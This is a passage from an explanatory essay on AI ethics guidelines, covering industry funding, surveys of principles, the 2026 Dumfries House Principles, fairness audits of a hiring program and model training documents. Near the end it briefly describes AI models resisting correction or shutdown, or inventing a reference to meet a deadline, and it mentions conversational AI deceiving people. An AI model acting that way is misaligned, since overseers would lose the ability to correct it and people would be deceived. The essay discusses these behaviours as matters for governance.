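The 97 per cent figure counts even a single internship decades ago as a tie. It also leaves out 16 professors with ethics papers whose funding is unknown, and if none of them had such a tie, the share would fall to 65 per cent. Professors who wrote on ethics were no more likely to have had a grant than other AI professors. The data therefore show that the industry pays for a great deal of computer science, but give little sign that it singled out ethics. They don't cover the philosophers and lawyers in the field.

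Abdalla and Abdalla argue that company money influences research without any plan to corrupt anyone, because people who need grants drift towards questions that funders like. It is easier to get funding for a technical definition of fairness than for an argument against selling the product. This is plausible, but counting grants cannot test it. A better test would compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers who study the same product. Timnit Gebru's case is some evidence against the argument, because she worked at Microsoft when she and Joy Buolamwini published the failings of Microsoft's face analysis.

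Some recipients reject the concern about motives. After Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million for an institute on AI ethics, Metzinger said that nobody believed the company was sincere. Christoph Lütge, the institute's head, replied in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) that it had no obligations to Facebook, and that "what counts for ethics is the outcome". His argument is fair but limited, because the outcome is hard to see if a gift's effect is to stop a law from passing.

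### Replies to the critics

Elettra Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that companies use ethics as a cover but thinks some critics have drawn the wrong lesson. They equate ethics with corporate advisory boards and voluntary codes, and so dismiss moral philosophy as public relations or ivory-tower talk, which she calls "ethics bashing". For Bietti, ethics is a way of asking which policy is better, and it doesn't favour self-regulation over law. Ochigame's demand for a ban on some uses of AI and Metzinger's demand for red lines are themselves moral judgements. Critics who reject ethics because companies abuse it can no longer explain why that abuse is wrong.

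Edward Harcourt, interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026) that criticism of AI can become a way for the rest of us to hide our own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

The factual claim that ethics is mostly public relations is also less well supported than its popularity suggests. Schiff and colleagues traced Thilo Hagendorff's well-known version of the claim to a book by Paula Boddington, who had written only that there was "a danger" of this. In *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) interviewed people in industry and found that firms varied considerably in how they used ethics.

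Even Ochigame gives an example of mixed motives. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and other Microsoft researchers published a paper that helped found the study of algorithmic fairness. Dwork told Ochigame that she had long worried about discriminatory advertising, and that managers encouraged the work because Microsoft was building a new advertising system and wanted it "free of regulatory problems". He believes her intentions were honest. Microsoft's interest was commercial, but other researchers could still use the results against the company.

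### Who wrote the documents?

Companies did not write the first AI ethics guidelines, nor did they write the most, according to the main surveys up to 2019. The British research councils' group drew up its rules for robotics in 2010, and the organisers of a workshop on fairness in machine learning published principles for accountable algorithms in 2016. IBM followed in January 2017. The surveys' figures for companies are close, though their figures for governments differ. If companies had invented AI ethics to avoid regulation, they should have written guidelines earlier and in greater numbers.

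| Issuer | Jobin and colleagues (2019) | Schiff and colleagues (2020) | Schiff and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | 26 (31%) | 50 (57%) | 54 (48%) |
| Companies | 19 (23%) | 20 (23%) | 26 (23%) |
| Others | 39 (46%) | 18 (20%) | 32 (29%) |
| Total | 84 | 88 | 112 |

Jobin and colleagues are often cited for finding nearly as many documents from government agencies (18) as from companies (19). The table gives 26 for government because it adds eight documents from intergovernmental bodies such as the G7, which they counted separately. The rest of the gap comes mainly from the two teams' different criteria. Jobin and colleagues searched Google for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", which is more likely to turn up a company's web page of principles than a national industrial strategy. Schiff and colleagues accepted any policy strategy with a substantial discussion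 of ethics, so their collection includes strategies from China, Mexico, Malta and Denmark, none of which is in the other list. They later checked their collection against Jobin's, and most of the documents they added came from non-governmental organisations.

In all three counts, companies wrote a little under a quarter of the documents. This is hard to reconcile with Ochigame's description of a field "conjured by a corporate lobby". Companies are the largest group in the AI Index's list, but that list runs to 2020, by which time many more of them had published guidelines. Counting documents by author also misses the influence companies had on documents published by others. The EU guidelines, for example, count as a public document, although half of their drafters came from industry.

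The contents of the guidelines give the critics more support. In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) checked whether each of their 112 documents discussed how a particular law applied to AI. More than half of the documents from public bodies did so in detail, compared with about a third from non-governmental organisations and a fifth from companies. Companies also gave high priority to problems that seem to have technical solutions, such as bias, as Ochigame's account predicts. But companies may have discussed law less for innocent reasons. Their documents averaged 14 pages, against 39 for public bodies, and a company may reasonably think that writing laws is the government's job.

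### How to tell sincerity from strategy

A published list of principles is poor evidence of motive, because a sincere company and a cynical one would both publish it. Useful evidence is an action that only one of them would be likely to take. Schiff and colleagues suggest looking for burdens the organisation has accepted, above all independent outside scrutiny. Wagner gives six conditions for taking a commitment seriously. The organisation should involve outsiders early and regularly, accept independent oversight, explain its decisions, justify its choice of values, avoid using ethics as a substitute for rights, and state what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

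However, cost alone can mislead. A rule that requires every firm to test for bias is cheap for Microsoft and expensive for a start-up, so Microsoft's support for it is compatible with both explanations. It would mean more if a company backed a restriction that hurt its own sales more than its rivals', or turned down a profitable contract before anyone had protested. Lobbying records would also help, because a company's published principle of transparency is less convincing if the company then opposed a bill to require it.

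The best evidence of why organisations wrote guidelines would be internal documents from before they announced them, but companies rarely release those. In 1954, American tobacco companies promised in newspaper advertisements to "cooperate closely" with the people responsible for public health, and they later funded thousands of scientific papers. Their reasons for funding the research became public only through litigation in 1998.

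## What do the guidelines say, and how far do they agree?

Most guidelines from the years around 2018 used the same few words, chiefly transparency, fairness, responsibility, privacy and the avoidance of harm. Researchers who compared them found much less agreement on what those words require and who should act on them. Most guidelines also had little or nothing on the environment, the workers who label training data, or the possibility of humans losing control of AI.

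### Four principles from medicine and a fifth

The best-known attempt to find a common core was *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018). A committee of twelve experts, chaired by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, compared six sets of principles: the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration, the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, and those from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, the House of Lords committee and the Partnership on AI.

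The Future of Life Institute drew up the 23 Asilomar principles with attendees of a conference in California in January 2017. They are arguably the broadest set, and they stand out for warning about an AI arms race and self-improving systems. The University of Montreal developed its declaration after a forum in November 2017 and opened the draft to comment. The declaration aims to promote the well-being of "all sentient creatures", including animals. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 guidelines (22 in the version published the next year) and found that only the Montreal Declaration dealt with democratic control of AI.

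The December 2017 version of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, to which 250 people contributed, says engineers should prioritize human well-being in every system they build. The document is also unusually long. Its 2019 edition has about 108,000 words, compared with 75 in Microsoft's list of principles.

Floridi and colleagues set aside items about research practice or an organisation's internal aims, which left 47 principles. They sorted these under four headings that are standard in medical ethics:

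- **Beneficence** means doing good. In the AI documents it covers human well-being, the common good and the state of the planet.
- **Non-maleficence** means doing no harm, which is a separate duty. A bank that never switched on its loan program would harm nobody with it, and do no good either. For AI, this heading covers privacy, security and caution about future capabilities.
- **Autonomy** is a patient's right to decide about treatment. People who use AI hand over some decisions willingly, so the committee took autonomy to mean choosing which decisions to delegate and being able to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.
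- **Justice** in medicine mostly concerns who gets treatment. The AI documents use it for ending discrimination, sharing the benefits of AI and protecting arrangements such as social insurance.

All six documents also contained demands to understand AI decisions or to hold somebody accountable for them, under names such as "transparency" and "intelligibility". The committee combined these demands into a fifth principle, explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for that. It thought AI needed this principle because a small number of people design systems that change the lives of nearly everyone else, and only experts, at best, can understand how those systems work.

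The other four principles depend on this one. A bank cannot tell whether its loan program does good or harm without knowing what it does to applicants. The bank's managers cannot sensibly delegate a decision without knowing how the program would make it. A wrongly rejected applicant gets no justice unless somebody is held responsible for the mistake, which requires some understanding of why it happened.

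This argument is stronger for accountability than for understanding. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, relying on trials to show that the drugs are safe and effective. A bank could likewise take full responsibility for a program it cannot explain, if it tested the results and compensated the people it wronged. A program's formula can also be public while nobody takes responsibility for its decisions. Because explicability covers both understanding and accountability, an organisation can provide only one of them and still claim to honour the principle.

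AI4People called for legal and regulatory measures as well as ethical principles. Its 20 recommendations included court procedures for examining algorithmic decisions, compensation for people harmed by AI, and an EU agency that would supervise AI products much as the European Medicines Agency supervises drugs.

### The words that 84 documents share

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena examined how common each principle was across the 84 documents they had collected by April 2019. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, which produced 3,457 labels, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped those labels by meaning into eleven principles.

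| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Ideas counted under it include |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | Explanation, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 (81%) | Equality, absence of bias, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 (71%) | Safety, security, prevention of harm |
| Responsibility | 60 (71%) | Accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | Personal information |
| Beneficence | 41 (49%) | Well-being, peace, the common good |
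| Freedom and autonomy | 34 (40%) | Consent, choice |
| Trust | 28 (33%) | Trust |
| Sustainability | 14 (17%) | Environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 (15%) | Dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 (7%) | Social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, and only five appeared in more than half. Guidelines mentioned preventing harm more often than doing good, which fits a period when their writers were reacting to scandals and public worry.

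Such counts depend heavily on how the researchers define their categories. Floridi and colleagues used five principles, and Jobin and colleagues used eleven. Corrêa and colleagues identified 17 in a 2023 review of 200 documents. Hagendorff used 22 narrower issues, and generally counted an issue only if the guideline discussed it in at least a paragraph.

Hagendorff's and Jobin's studies agree more closely on the most common themes than their separate counts indicate, because they grouped the themes differently. Hagendorff found privacy, accountability and fairness each in 17 of his 21 guidelines, and transparency in only 15. Transparency ranked lower than in Jobin's study because he counted explainability separately. Eighteen of his guidelines, or 86 per cent, covered transparency, explainability or both, which is almost exactly Jobin's figure for transparency. He also found solidarity in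 ten guidelines, a far higher share than Jobin's 7 per cent, because he grouped it with inclusion, which Jobin and colleagues had placed under justice.

The agreement among the guidelines is less impressive because they were not all written independently. Jobin's collection includes AI4People and all six sets of principles that AI4People combined. Nearly a quarter of Hagendorff's collection consists of three yearly reports from the AI Now Institute and two versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*. Some drafting groups also shared members, such as Floridi and Virginia Dignum, who served on both the AI4People committee and the EU's expert group. A copied principle can still be right, but the 73 mentions of transparency represent fewer than 73 separate judgements that it matters.

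### What transparency would require of a bank

Jobin and colleagues found that even on the most widely shared principle, guidelines differed over what organisations should disclose, to whom and for what purpose. The table shows how some of these demands apply to the loan program.

| What the guideline wants disclosed | What the bank would do | What a rejected applicant would learn |
|---|---|---|
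| The use of AI | State on the form that a program scores applications | That a program was involved |
| Source code | Publish the software | Very little, if the score depends on millions of fitted weights |
| The use of data | List the records that the program draws on | Whether the bank looked at, say, her postcode |
| Limitations | Publish the program's known weaknesses | Whether the score is unreliable for people like her |
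| Responsibility | Name the department in charge | Where to complain |
| An explanation in plain language | Give the main reasons for the refusal | What she might change before she applies again |

A bank could take any one of these steps and call itself transparent. The easiest is to mention the program on the form, but that would not help the applicant challenge the decision.

The demands also varied by type of organisation. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of outside audits of AI systems. Companies more often proposed technical solutions, such as software that generates explanations. Both approaches can be useful, but a company that explains its own program chooses what to reveal.

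Guidelines also gave different reasons for transparency, including reducing harm, complying with the law, building public trust and supporting democratic debate. These aims can conflict. If the bank mainly wants trust, it has a reason to publish a reassuring summary, but an auditor needs the material that might show that trust is misplaced. One guideline warned against trusting AI too much, while another proposed ensuring that AI meets public expectations instead of demanding that people understand it.

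The guidelines also differed on who was responsible, naming developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Some even allowed for holding an AI system accountable much like a person, which the British roboticists had ruled out in 2010.

### Who and what was missing

American organisations issued 21 of Jobin's 84 documents and British ones 13, together 40 per cent of the total. EU institutions and organisations in EU member states issued another 19. No African or South American country was represented except through international bodies. "The global south is missing in the landscape", Jobin said in Science|Business' *Who should write the rules for AI?* (2019).

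Jobin's search probably made the gap between regions look larger than it was, because it accepted only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. This excluded guidelines available only in languages such as Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic or Chinese. The 112 documents that Schiff and colleagues collected came from 25 countries, compared with 17 in Jobin's collection. But language cannot explain why so few guidelines came from English-speaking countries in Africa. Governments from every region later had a formal role in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

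Jobin and colleagues worried that rich countries would neglect local knowledge and the demands of global fairness. A country that buys most of its AI from abroad might care more about whether a model works in its languages and who keeps the data than about how engineers document the model. Only two of the guidelines Hagendorff reviewed dealt with cultural differences, and both were versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*.

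Guidelines also covered the people AI might affect more than the people and materials needed to make it. Before a program can learn to recognise a pedestrian, someone usually has to mark the pedestrians in thousands of images, often for low pay. Other workers remove violent or abusive material, and data centres use large amounts of electricity. Hagendorff found only one guideline that covered this kind of work or electricity use, AI Now's report for 2018. Eight guidelines covered the future of employment, so the jobs AI might destroy got more attention than the jobs it was creating. Sustainability appeared more often in Jobin's count, in 14 documents, but some of them used the word to refer to peace or a fairer society.

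Hagendorff gave two explanations for what the guidelines covered and what they left out. The first was that the most common issues, such as privacy and fairness, are ones engineers can address with a technical fix. This is plausible, since software can measure a difference in error rates more easily than it can improve a labeller's wages. The second was the shortage of women, who made up 37 per cent of the authors named in the guidelines. Drawing on the psychologist Carol Gilligan, he argued that men tend to approach moral problems through rules and calculation, and women through care and relationships. His evidence for this is thin. Women led AI Now, but it also specialised in the social effects of AI, so either could explain what its reports covered.

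### Present harms or extreme risks?

Hagendorff found existential risk, meaning danger to the survival of humanity, the most striking omission, and reported that none of his guidelines discussed it. This is an overstatement, because his collection included the Asilomar principles, which warn about self-improving AI, but he was right that the subject was rare. He suggested that most guidelines came from people with a background in computer science, and that "real" experts generally found the idea of human-like general AI "rather absurd". He thought the fear was more common among people without technical experience in AI, such as Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates.

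His remark reflects a lasting dispute in the field. People who prioritize present harms point to the defendants, job applicants and pedestrians whom automated systems have already affected. They see forecasts of superintelligence as speculation that diverts money and attention from those people, and they suspect that companies like to discuss distant catastrophes because doing so requires little of them today. People who prioritize extreme risks reply that some mistakes cannot be undone, so it makes no sense to wait for the first victims. In their view, even a small chance of a disaster that affects everyone could outweigh many smaller harms.

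The two sides disagree partly about how likely it is that AI humans cannot control will arrive soon. If it is centuries away, money spent on it in 2018 was mostly wasted. If it is one or two decades away, guidelines that ignored it left out an important problem. They also disagree about whether attention to one problem takes attention away from the other. In engineering it often does not, since testing before release, reporting accidents and giving staff a working off switch would help with both the loan program and a far more capable system. But research budgets and places on committees are limited, and Floridi and Dignum threatened to resign over a section on long-term risks in the EU guidelines.

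AI4People placed Asilomar's warnings under non-maleficence, along with privacy, so someone who read only its five principles would not know that the source documents differed on how powerful AI might become.

### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. They included Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026). The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs, then developed a set of principles in confidential talks and published it on 4 December. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) also lists participants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and charities.

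The table paraphrases the ten headings given in Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) and matches each with its nearest counterpart in the earlier documents.

| Dumfries House heading, in short | Nearest earlier counterpart |
|---|---|
| AI is essential to human progress | Beneficence |
| Developers should be prudent at the frontier | Asilomar's caution about future capabilities |
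| AI must serve people and the environment | Beneficence and sustainability |
| Those with power over AI must answer for it | Responsibility |
| Humans must stay accountable when the stakes are highest | Responsibility and autonomy |
| The principles cover physical as well as digital AI | The British rules for robotics of 2010 |
| AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design | Non-maleficence and transparency |
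| People should share the benefits and burdens fairly | Justice and solidarity |
| AI should create more fulfilling work | Dignity and solidarity |
| AI should widen access to education | Beneficence and justice |

The largest change since 2018 concerns extreme risks. Few guidelines besides Asilomar's addressed them in 2018, but they now appear in a text that the leading AI companies helped to write. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), the text calls on developers to address "potential existential risks" and requires humans to remain in control of the technology. At the launch, Hassabis, himself an AI developer, spoke of "real and serious risks" and said that safety and security research needed about ten times more money and talent.

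However, the heading on high stakes refers to accountability, which is weaker than control. A manager can be accountable for a system that nobody was able to stop, so preventing a catastrophe requires control beforehand.

The text still covers present harms. Thesis9 reports that the text calls for people to be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most serious decisions about them, for example in medicine, schools or the courts. The text also calls for special protection from manipulation for children and vulnerable adults. Since 2018, the GDPR has already given people in the EU a similar right of appeal for decisions that involve no human at all.

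None of the ten headings names privacy or discrimination, two of the main concerns of 2018. Fairness now refers to sharing the benefits and burdens of AI, whereas in earlier guidelines it often meant equal treatment by a program. The drafters may see privacy and discrimination as less urgent because laws already cover much of both. The demand that AI be "honest" is newer. It reflects the development of systems that talk to people and can deceive them in conversation, which a credit-scoring program can't do.

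The environment, once a marginal concern, now shares one of the ten headings with human beings, partly because of the host's influence. The King has campaigned on the environment for decades, and *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026), written for the King's foundation, emphasises "the wisdom of the natural world". The text also responds to local opposition to data centres, which was a minor issue in 2018.

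The Dumfries House Principles were written for the largest companies and cannot represent everything that organisations published in 2026. Like the older guidelines, they are voluntary, and nobody checks whether companies follow them. Ditchley describes the companies' staff as contributors but does not call the companies signatories, so it is unclear what each company has promised. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, welcomed the principles but said that companies could not go on acting as though they alone decide what happens.

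The headings are also not ranked by priority. Suppose a company has a new model that could speed up the search for medicines, and its safety team wants six more months to find out whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. The company could cite the heading on human progress to justify an early release, or the heading on prudence to justify a delay.

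## How is a guideline supposed to reduce harm?

Principles can prevent harm only if somebody turns them into decisions. A guideline relies on a chain of five steps:

1. Someone states a principle, such as fairness.
2. Someone turns it into a requirement, such as comparing interview rates for men and women.
3. The requirement changes a decision about how to design a system, or whether to use it at all.
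4. Someone checks the decision and its results.
5. Failure costs the people responsible something, such as money, a contract or their reputation.

A conscientious engineer may need only the first three steps. The last two matter most when the right decision is expensive.

### Seven requirements and one hiring program

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI worked through more of the steps from principles to practice than most guideline writers did. It received more than 500 comments on its draft, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The final text derives seven requirements from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) then turned the requirements into questions that organisations can ask themselves. The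 group had tried out an earlier version on companies and interviewed fifty of them in depth.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for sales jobs, and a program trained on past hiring decisions recommends whom to interview. The second column below contains shortened versions of some of the group's questions, and the other two columns apply them to this program.

| Requirement | What the group asks | What the company could measure | What someone still has to judge |
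|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Do users rely on the system too much? Have its overseers had training? | How often recruiters overrule the program | Whether few overrulings mean a good program or inattentive recruiters |
| Technical robustness and safety | Are the data current and representative? Does anyone monitor accuracy? | The share of wrong recommendations each month | What counts as a wrong recommendation |
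| Privacy and data governance | Does the system use as little personal data as possible? | How much accuracy falls without each item | Whether a small gain justifies using home addresses |
| Transparency | Can the organisation trace a decision and explain it to users? | Whether recruiters can correctly state the reasons for a recommendation | How far to simplify an explanation |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Which definition of fairness applies, and who had a say in it? | Interview rates and error rates for each group | Which groups and which measure matter |
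| Societal and environmental well-being | Could staff lose skills? How much energy does the system use? | Recruiters' performance without the program; electricity used | How much loss of skill is acceptable |
| Accountability | Can independent outsiders audit the system? Can people get redress? | Appeals received and decisions reversed | Who is independent enough to audit |

The expert group asks organisations, "Did you consider other definitions of fairness before choosing this one?" It also asks whether they consulted the affected communities about the definition and whether they have a way to measure the result. To see how much depends on the answers, suppose experienced recruiters read all 1,000 applications with the names removed and decide who is qualified.

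| | Men (600 applicants) | Women (400 applicants) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for interview | 180 (30%) | 84 (21%) |
| Qualified, in the recruiters' opinion | 240 | 120 |
| Qualified applicants whom the program recommended | 144 of 240 (60%) | 66 of 120 (55%) |
| Recommended applicants who were qualified | 144 of 180 (80%) | 66 of 84 (79%) |

The interview rate for women is 70 per cent of the rate for men. Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, anything below 80 per cent is a warning sign of discrimination. The gap is much smaller among qualified applicants, and the program's recommendations are almost equally reliable for both sexes. The assessment list doesn't set a threshold or prescribe a measure of fairness, so the company could choose the last row, report near parity, and truthfully answer that it had measured fairness.

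Whether that would be a good choice depends on how fairly the recruiters judged the applicants. If they marked women down for career breaks that have no bearing on sales work, more than 120 women were qualified, and the interview rates are the better guide. If the men who applied had more relevant experience, equal interview rates would mean passing over stronger candidates. More data of the same kind would not settle this, because someone has to decide what "qualified" means. Most companies would not even have the recruiters' verdicts. They learn how the people they hire perform, but not how the people they reject would have done.

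The company then has several design options. Inviting 12 more women would raise their interview rate to 24 per cent, exactly four-fifths of the men's. But the company could not set a lower pass mark for women, because American law has forbidden different cut-off scores by sex on employment tests since 1991. It could stop the program from using career breaks, retrain it and measure again. It could also interview more people of both sexes, which would take more of recruiters' time. Or it could give up the program, an option the expert group includes under human oversight and one consistent with Weizenbaum's view that some tasks should not be given to computers.

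Some problems will not show up in such figures. If ten applicants are blind, one more interview changes their interview rate by ten percentage points, so the rate is weak evidence of how the program treats blind people. The company would learn more by asking blind people to try the application form with a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud. The company also needs to test directly whether recruiters are checking the program's recommendations. Recruiters who overrule the program three times in 1,000 may be agreeing with good advice or approving everything, and the company can find out which by planting a few plainly bad recommendations.

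The assessment list is weakest at the last two steps of the chain. Organisations assess themselves, may use only the parts they find relevant, and face no pass mark. Many of the questions are about whether a procedure exists, so an organisation can answer yes whatever the results. The experts do not guarantee that a system assessed this way meets their seven requirements, but they do recommend outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, and a written record of how the organisation resolved conflicts between requirements. That record could be the most useful part, because a manager who has to write down why the company preferred the last row of the table to the first may later have to defend the choice to an auditor or a court.

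### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Floridi's committee borrowed four of its five principles from medical ethics, where they have shaped training and practice for decades. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that these principles would probably have less effect on AI. In medicine, they work alongside common aims, a long professional history, tested methods and strong accountability, none of which AI development had to a comparable degree.

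Doctors and patients broadly share the goal of improving the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. A hiring software firm's customer is the employer, and the applicant may never learn the firm's name. Mittelstadt wrote that private developers owe their main duties to shareholders, which makes weighing public against private interests adversarial. He acknowledged that hospitals also have budgets and drug companies also have shareholders, but argued that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to either.

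This difference has narrowed only slightly. Anthropic is now a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But under Delaware law, where both are registered, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so it gives a rejected job applicant no rights. Common aims are easier to find within a single sector. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Code of Conduct Framework* (2025), for example, makes human health a primary aim of AI in medicine. A company selling one model to hospitals, recruiters and advertisers has no equivalent primary aim.

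Medicine's norms also took a long time to develop, often in response to atrocities. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with doctors' professional conduct and was paternalistic towards patients. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people. The US National Research Act of 1974 followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left black men with syphilis untreated. Mittelstadt found no comparable history in AI, whose developers come from many disciplines and often never see the people their systems affect. The main computing bodies' codes were short and theoretical.

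By 2026, leading AI companies usually published a report on a new model's abilities and risks, and had people try to make the model misbehave before release. The *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, on a University of Oxford website, contains a draft oath in which signatories would declare their commitment to the dignity and worth of every person. But an engineer who ignored these practices and the oath could still find work, because AI developers don't need a licence.

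The third difference, according to Mittelstadt, is that medicine has proven methods for putting its principles into practice and AI development does not. He argued that doctors seldom reason directly from principles. They follow hospital policies and earlier cases, and ethics committees handle the hard ones. He thought AI developers had no proven equivalent and could not deduce one from the principles. Getting from "fairness" to a specific measure, such as an interview rate, takes a series of choices, and agreeing on the principle does not justify any of them. He described fairness and dignity as "essentially contested concepts", meaning that reasonable people with different political and philosophical beliefs understand them differently. Everyone may be able to sign a document only because it leaves those disagreements out.

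Companies have since done more to fill this gap. Microsoft now distinguishes its AI principles, which it calls guidelines, from its Responsible AI Standard, which collects the practices its teams should follow. Statistical tests for bias are easy to obtain, but in the hiring example they produced several defensible answers, and the company still had to choose among them. Hospitals face hard choices too, but their ethics committees have some authority over those choices and can draw on past cases. Few companies have a committee that could stop a product over a disputed definition of fairness.

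Accountability has changed most since 2019. A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, and the patient can sue. Mittelstadt found that AI had little comparable accountability outside areas such as data protection, and he cited research in which codes affected conduct only where organisations enforced them. The EU's AI Act now sets fines for breaching some duties that were once voluntary. In the United States, a federal court in 2024 allowed a rejected applicant to pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which sells hiring software. The court accepted as plausible his argument that employers had delegated part of their hiring, including the rejection of applicants, to Workday's programs.

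These measures apply to companies. That partly answers a question raised in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which is who a standard for AI could be imposed on. The measures also fit Mittelstadt's advice to treat ethics as a duty of organisations as well as individual engineers. He also proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with face recognition for the police, but that idea has made little progress.

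### What principles can do without enforcement

Few defenders of principles would claim that principles alone are enough, so the dispute is over how much they add. They can provide a shared vocabulary, and Mittelstadt accepts that they have done so in medicine and can focus public debate on AI. An engineer who is uneasy about the hiring program can raise it as a fairness problem under the company's own policy, which is harder to dismiss than a personal feeling. But colleagues may mean different things by "fairness". A statistician may mean equal error rates, while a recruiter may mean that everyone filled in the same form.

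A published principle is also a commitment that employees, customers, journalists and sometimes regulators can quote back at the company. ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Responsible AI Principles*, an entry on a website that tracks company policies, describes the principles as voluntary but adds that the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive public claims about AI ethics. This gives companies a reason to stay vague, because it is hard to prove that a firm broke a promise to "treat people fairly". Anyone with access to the records can check whether a firm kept a promise to compare interview rates every quarter. Critics can therefore use a commitment more effectively once the company has turned it into a requirement.

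Defenders can also point out that the American Medical Association adopted its first code 127 years before the National Research Act, so the lack of strong institutions for AI in 2019 might only have shown that the field was young. This is a fair reason to think principles can eventually work, but it is less reassuring about the years before they do. Medicine's worst abuses happened while it already had codes, and a company can put a new AI product in front of millions of people within weeks.

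### Written values as training material

The guidelines discussed so far are meant for people to read. AI companies now also write documents that they use to train their models. These model behaviour documents set out the values and conduct that a company wants its model to show. Anthropic published a constitution for its model, Claude, in 2023 and a much longer one in January 2026. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024.

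Microsoft released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026 and asked for comments. The code covers the company's in-house models, called MAI (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). It does not cover the OpenAI models that Microsoft also sells. The draft is 37 pages long and is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It would require models never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways that people can understand (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). Models would also have to count any violation of the code as a failure. This rule is aimed at systems that go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. For instance, a model told to fill a vacancy by Friday should miss the deadline rather than invent a reference.

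A language model does not obey such a text merely because it exists. Developers have to use it to change the model's weights. Anthropic described one way of doing this in 2022:

1. The model drafts an answer to a difficult request, such as a recruiter asking it to screen out women who might soon have children.
2. Developers show the model its draft together with a principle from the document, and tell it to criticise and rewrite the draft.
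3. They train the model on the rewritten answers, which makes similar answers more likely in future.
4. The model writes pairs of answers to new requests, and a model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. Developers use these choices to train a second program that scores answers.
5. They adjust the first model's weights so that its answers earn higher scores, a process called reinforcement learning.

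In 2024 OpenAI described a variation on this method in which a model is given the relevant safety rules and works through difficult requests, then trains on the resulting reasoning and answers without being shown the rules. Anthropic also has Claude use the constitution to write training material, including example conversations. OpenAI originally wrote the Model Spec partly as instructions for the staff who write and grade training examples.

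This kind of training can replace much of the third step in the chain, because the text shapes the product without an engineer applying it to each case. But the gap Mittelstadt described between principle and requirement remains. When a model picks the "fairer" of two answers, it applies some meaning of fairness, and the developers may not know which. The training also produces only a tendency, which can fail on requests unlike those in training.

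A model can behave well in each conversation and still produce an unfair result overall. Suppose recruiters at hundreds of firms ask a chatbot to assess one CV at a time. The chatbot could give a reasonable-sounding answer every time and still recommend women at 70 per cent of the rate for men. It wouldn't have access to the totals, so the employers or an auditor would have to collect them.

Another difference is that a sentence in a training document can help produce the behaviour it describes. This is behind a dispute between Microsoft and Anthropic. eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* reports that Anthropic's constitution leaves open whether Claude has well-being or experiences anything like satisfaction or discomfort. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called this "really, really dangerous", because it could encourage both Claude and its users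 to treat Claude's answers as signs of something humanlike. He is right that once a company has trained a model on such a passage, the model's talk of discomfort is poor evidence that it feels any. Denials are also poor evidence when a model has been trained to make them, since it would make them whether or not it had feelings.

An engineer can question a guideline, refuse to follow it or resign, and an employer can dismiss an engineer who ignores it. A model has no job or money to lose, so the consequences of failure still have to fall on the company. Microsoft's rule that its models should treat any violation as a failure covers how they should weigh a task against the code, but it doesn't specify a penalty for Microsoft if they get this wrong.

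When a company publishes its guidelines, outsiders can partly check whether its systems follow them. If a chatbot refuses a request or gives offensive advice, users can compare its answer with the document and see whether the company intended it. Researchers can send a released model thousands of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name to see whether the name affects its assessment. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes an alliance with 18 universities on six continents for "red teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Such groups could test a model against the guidelines, although a company that organises its own testers has some influence over what they examine.

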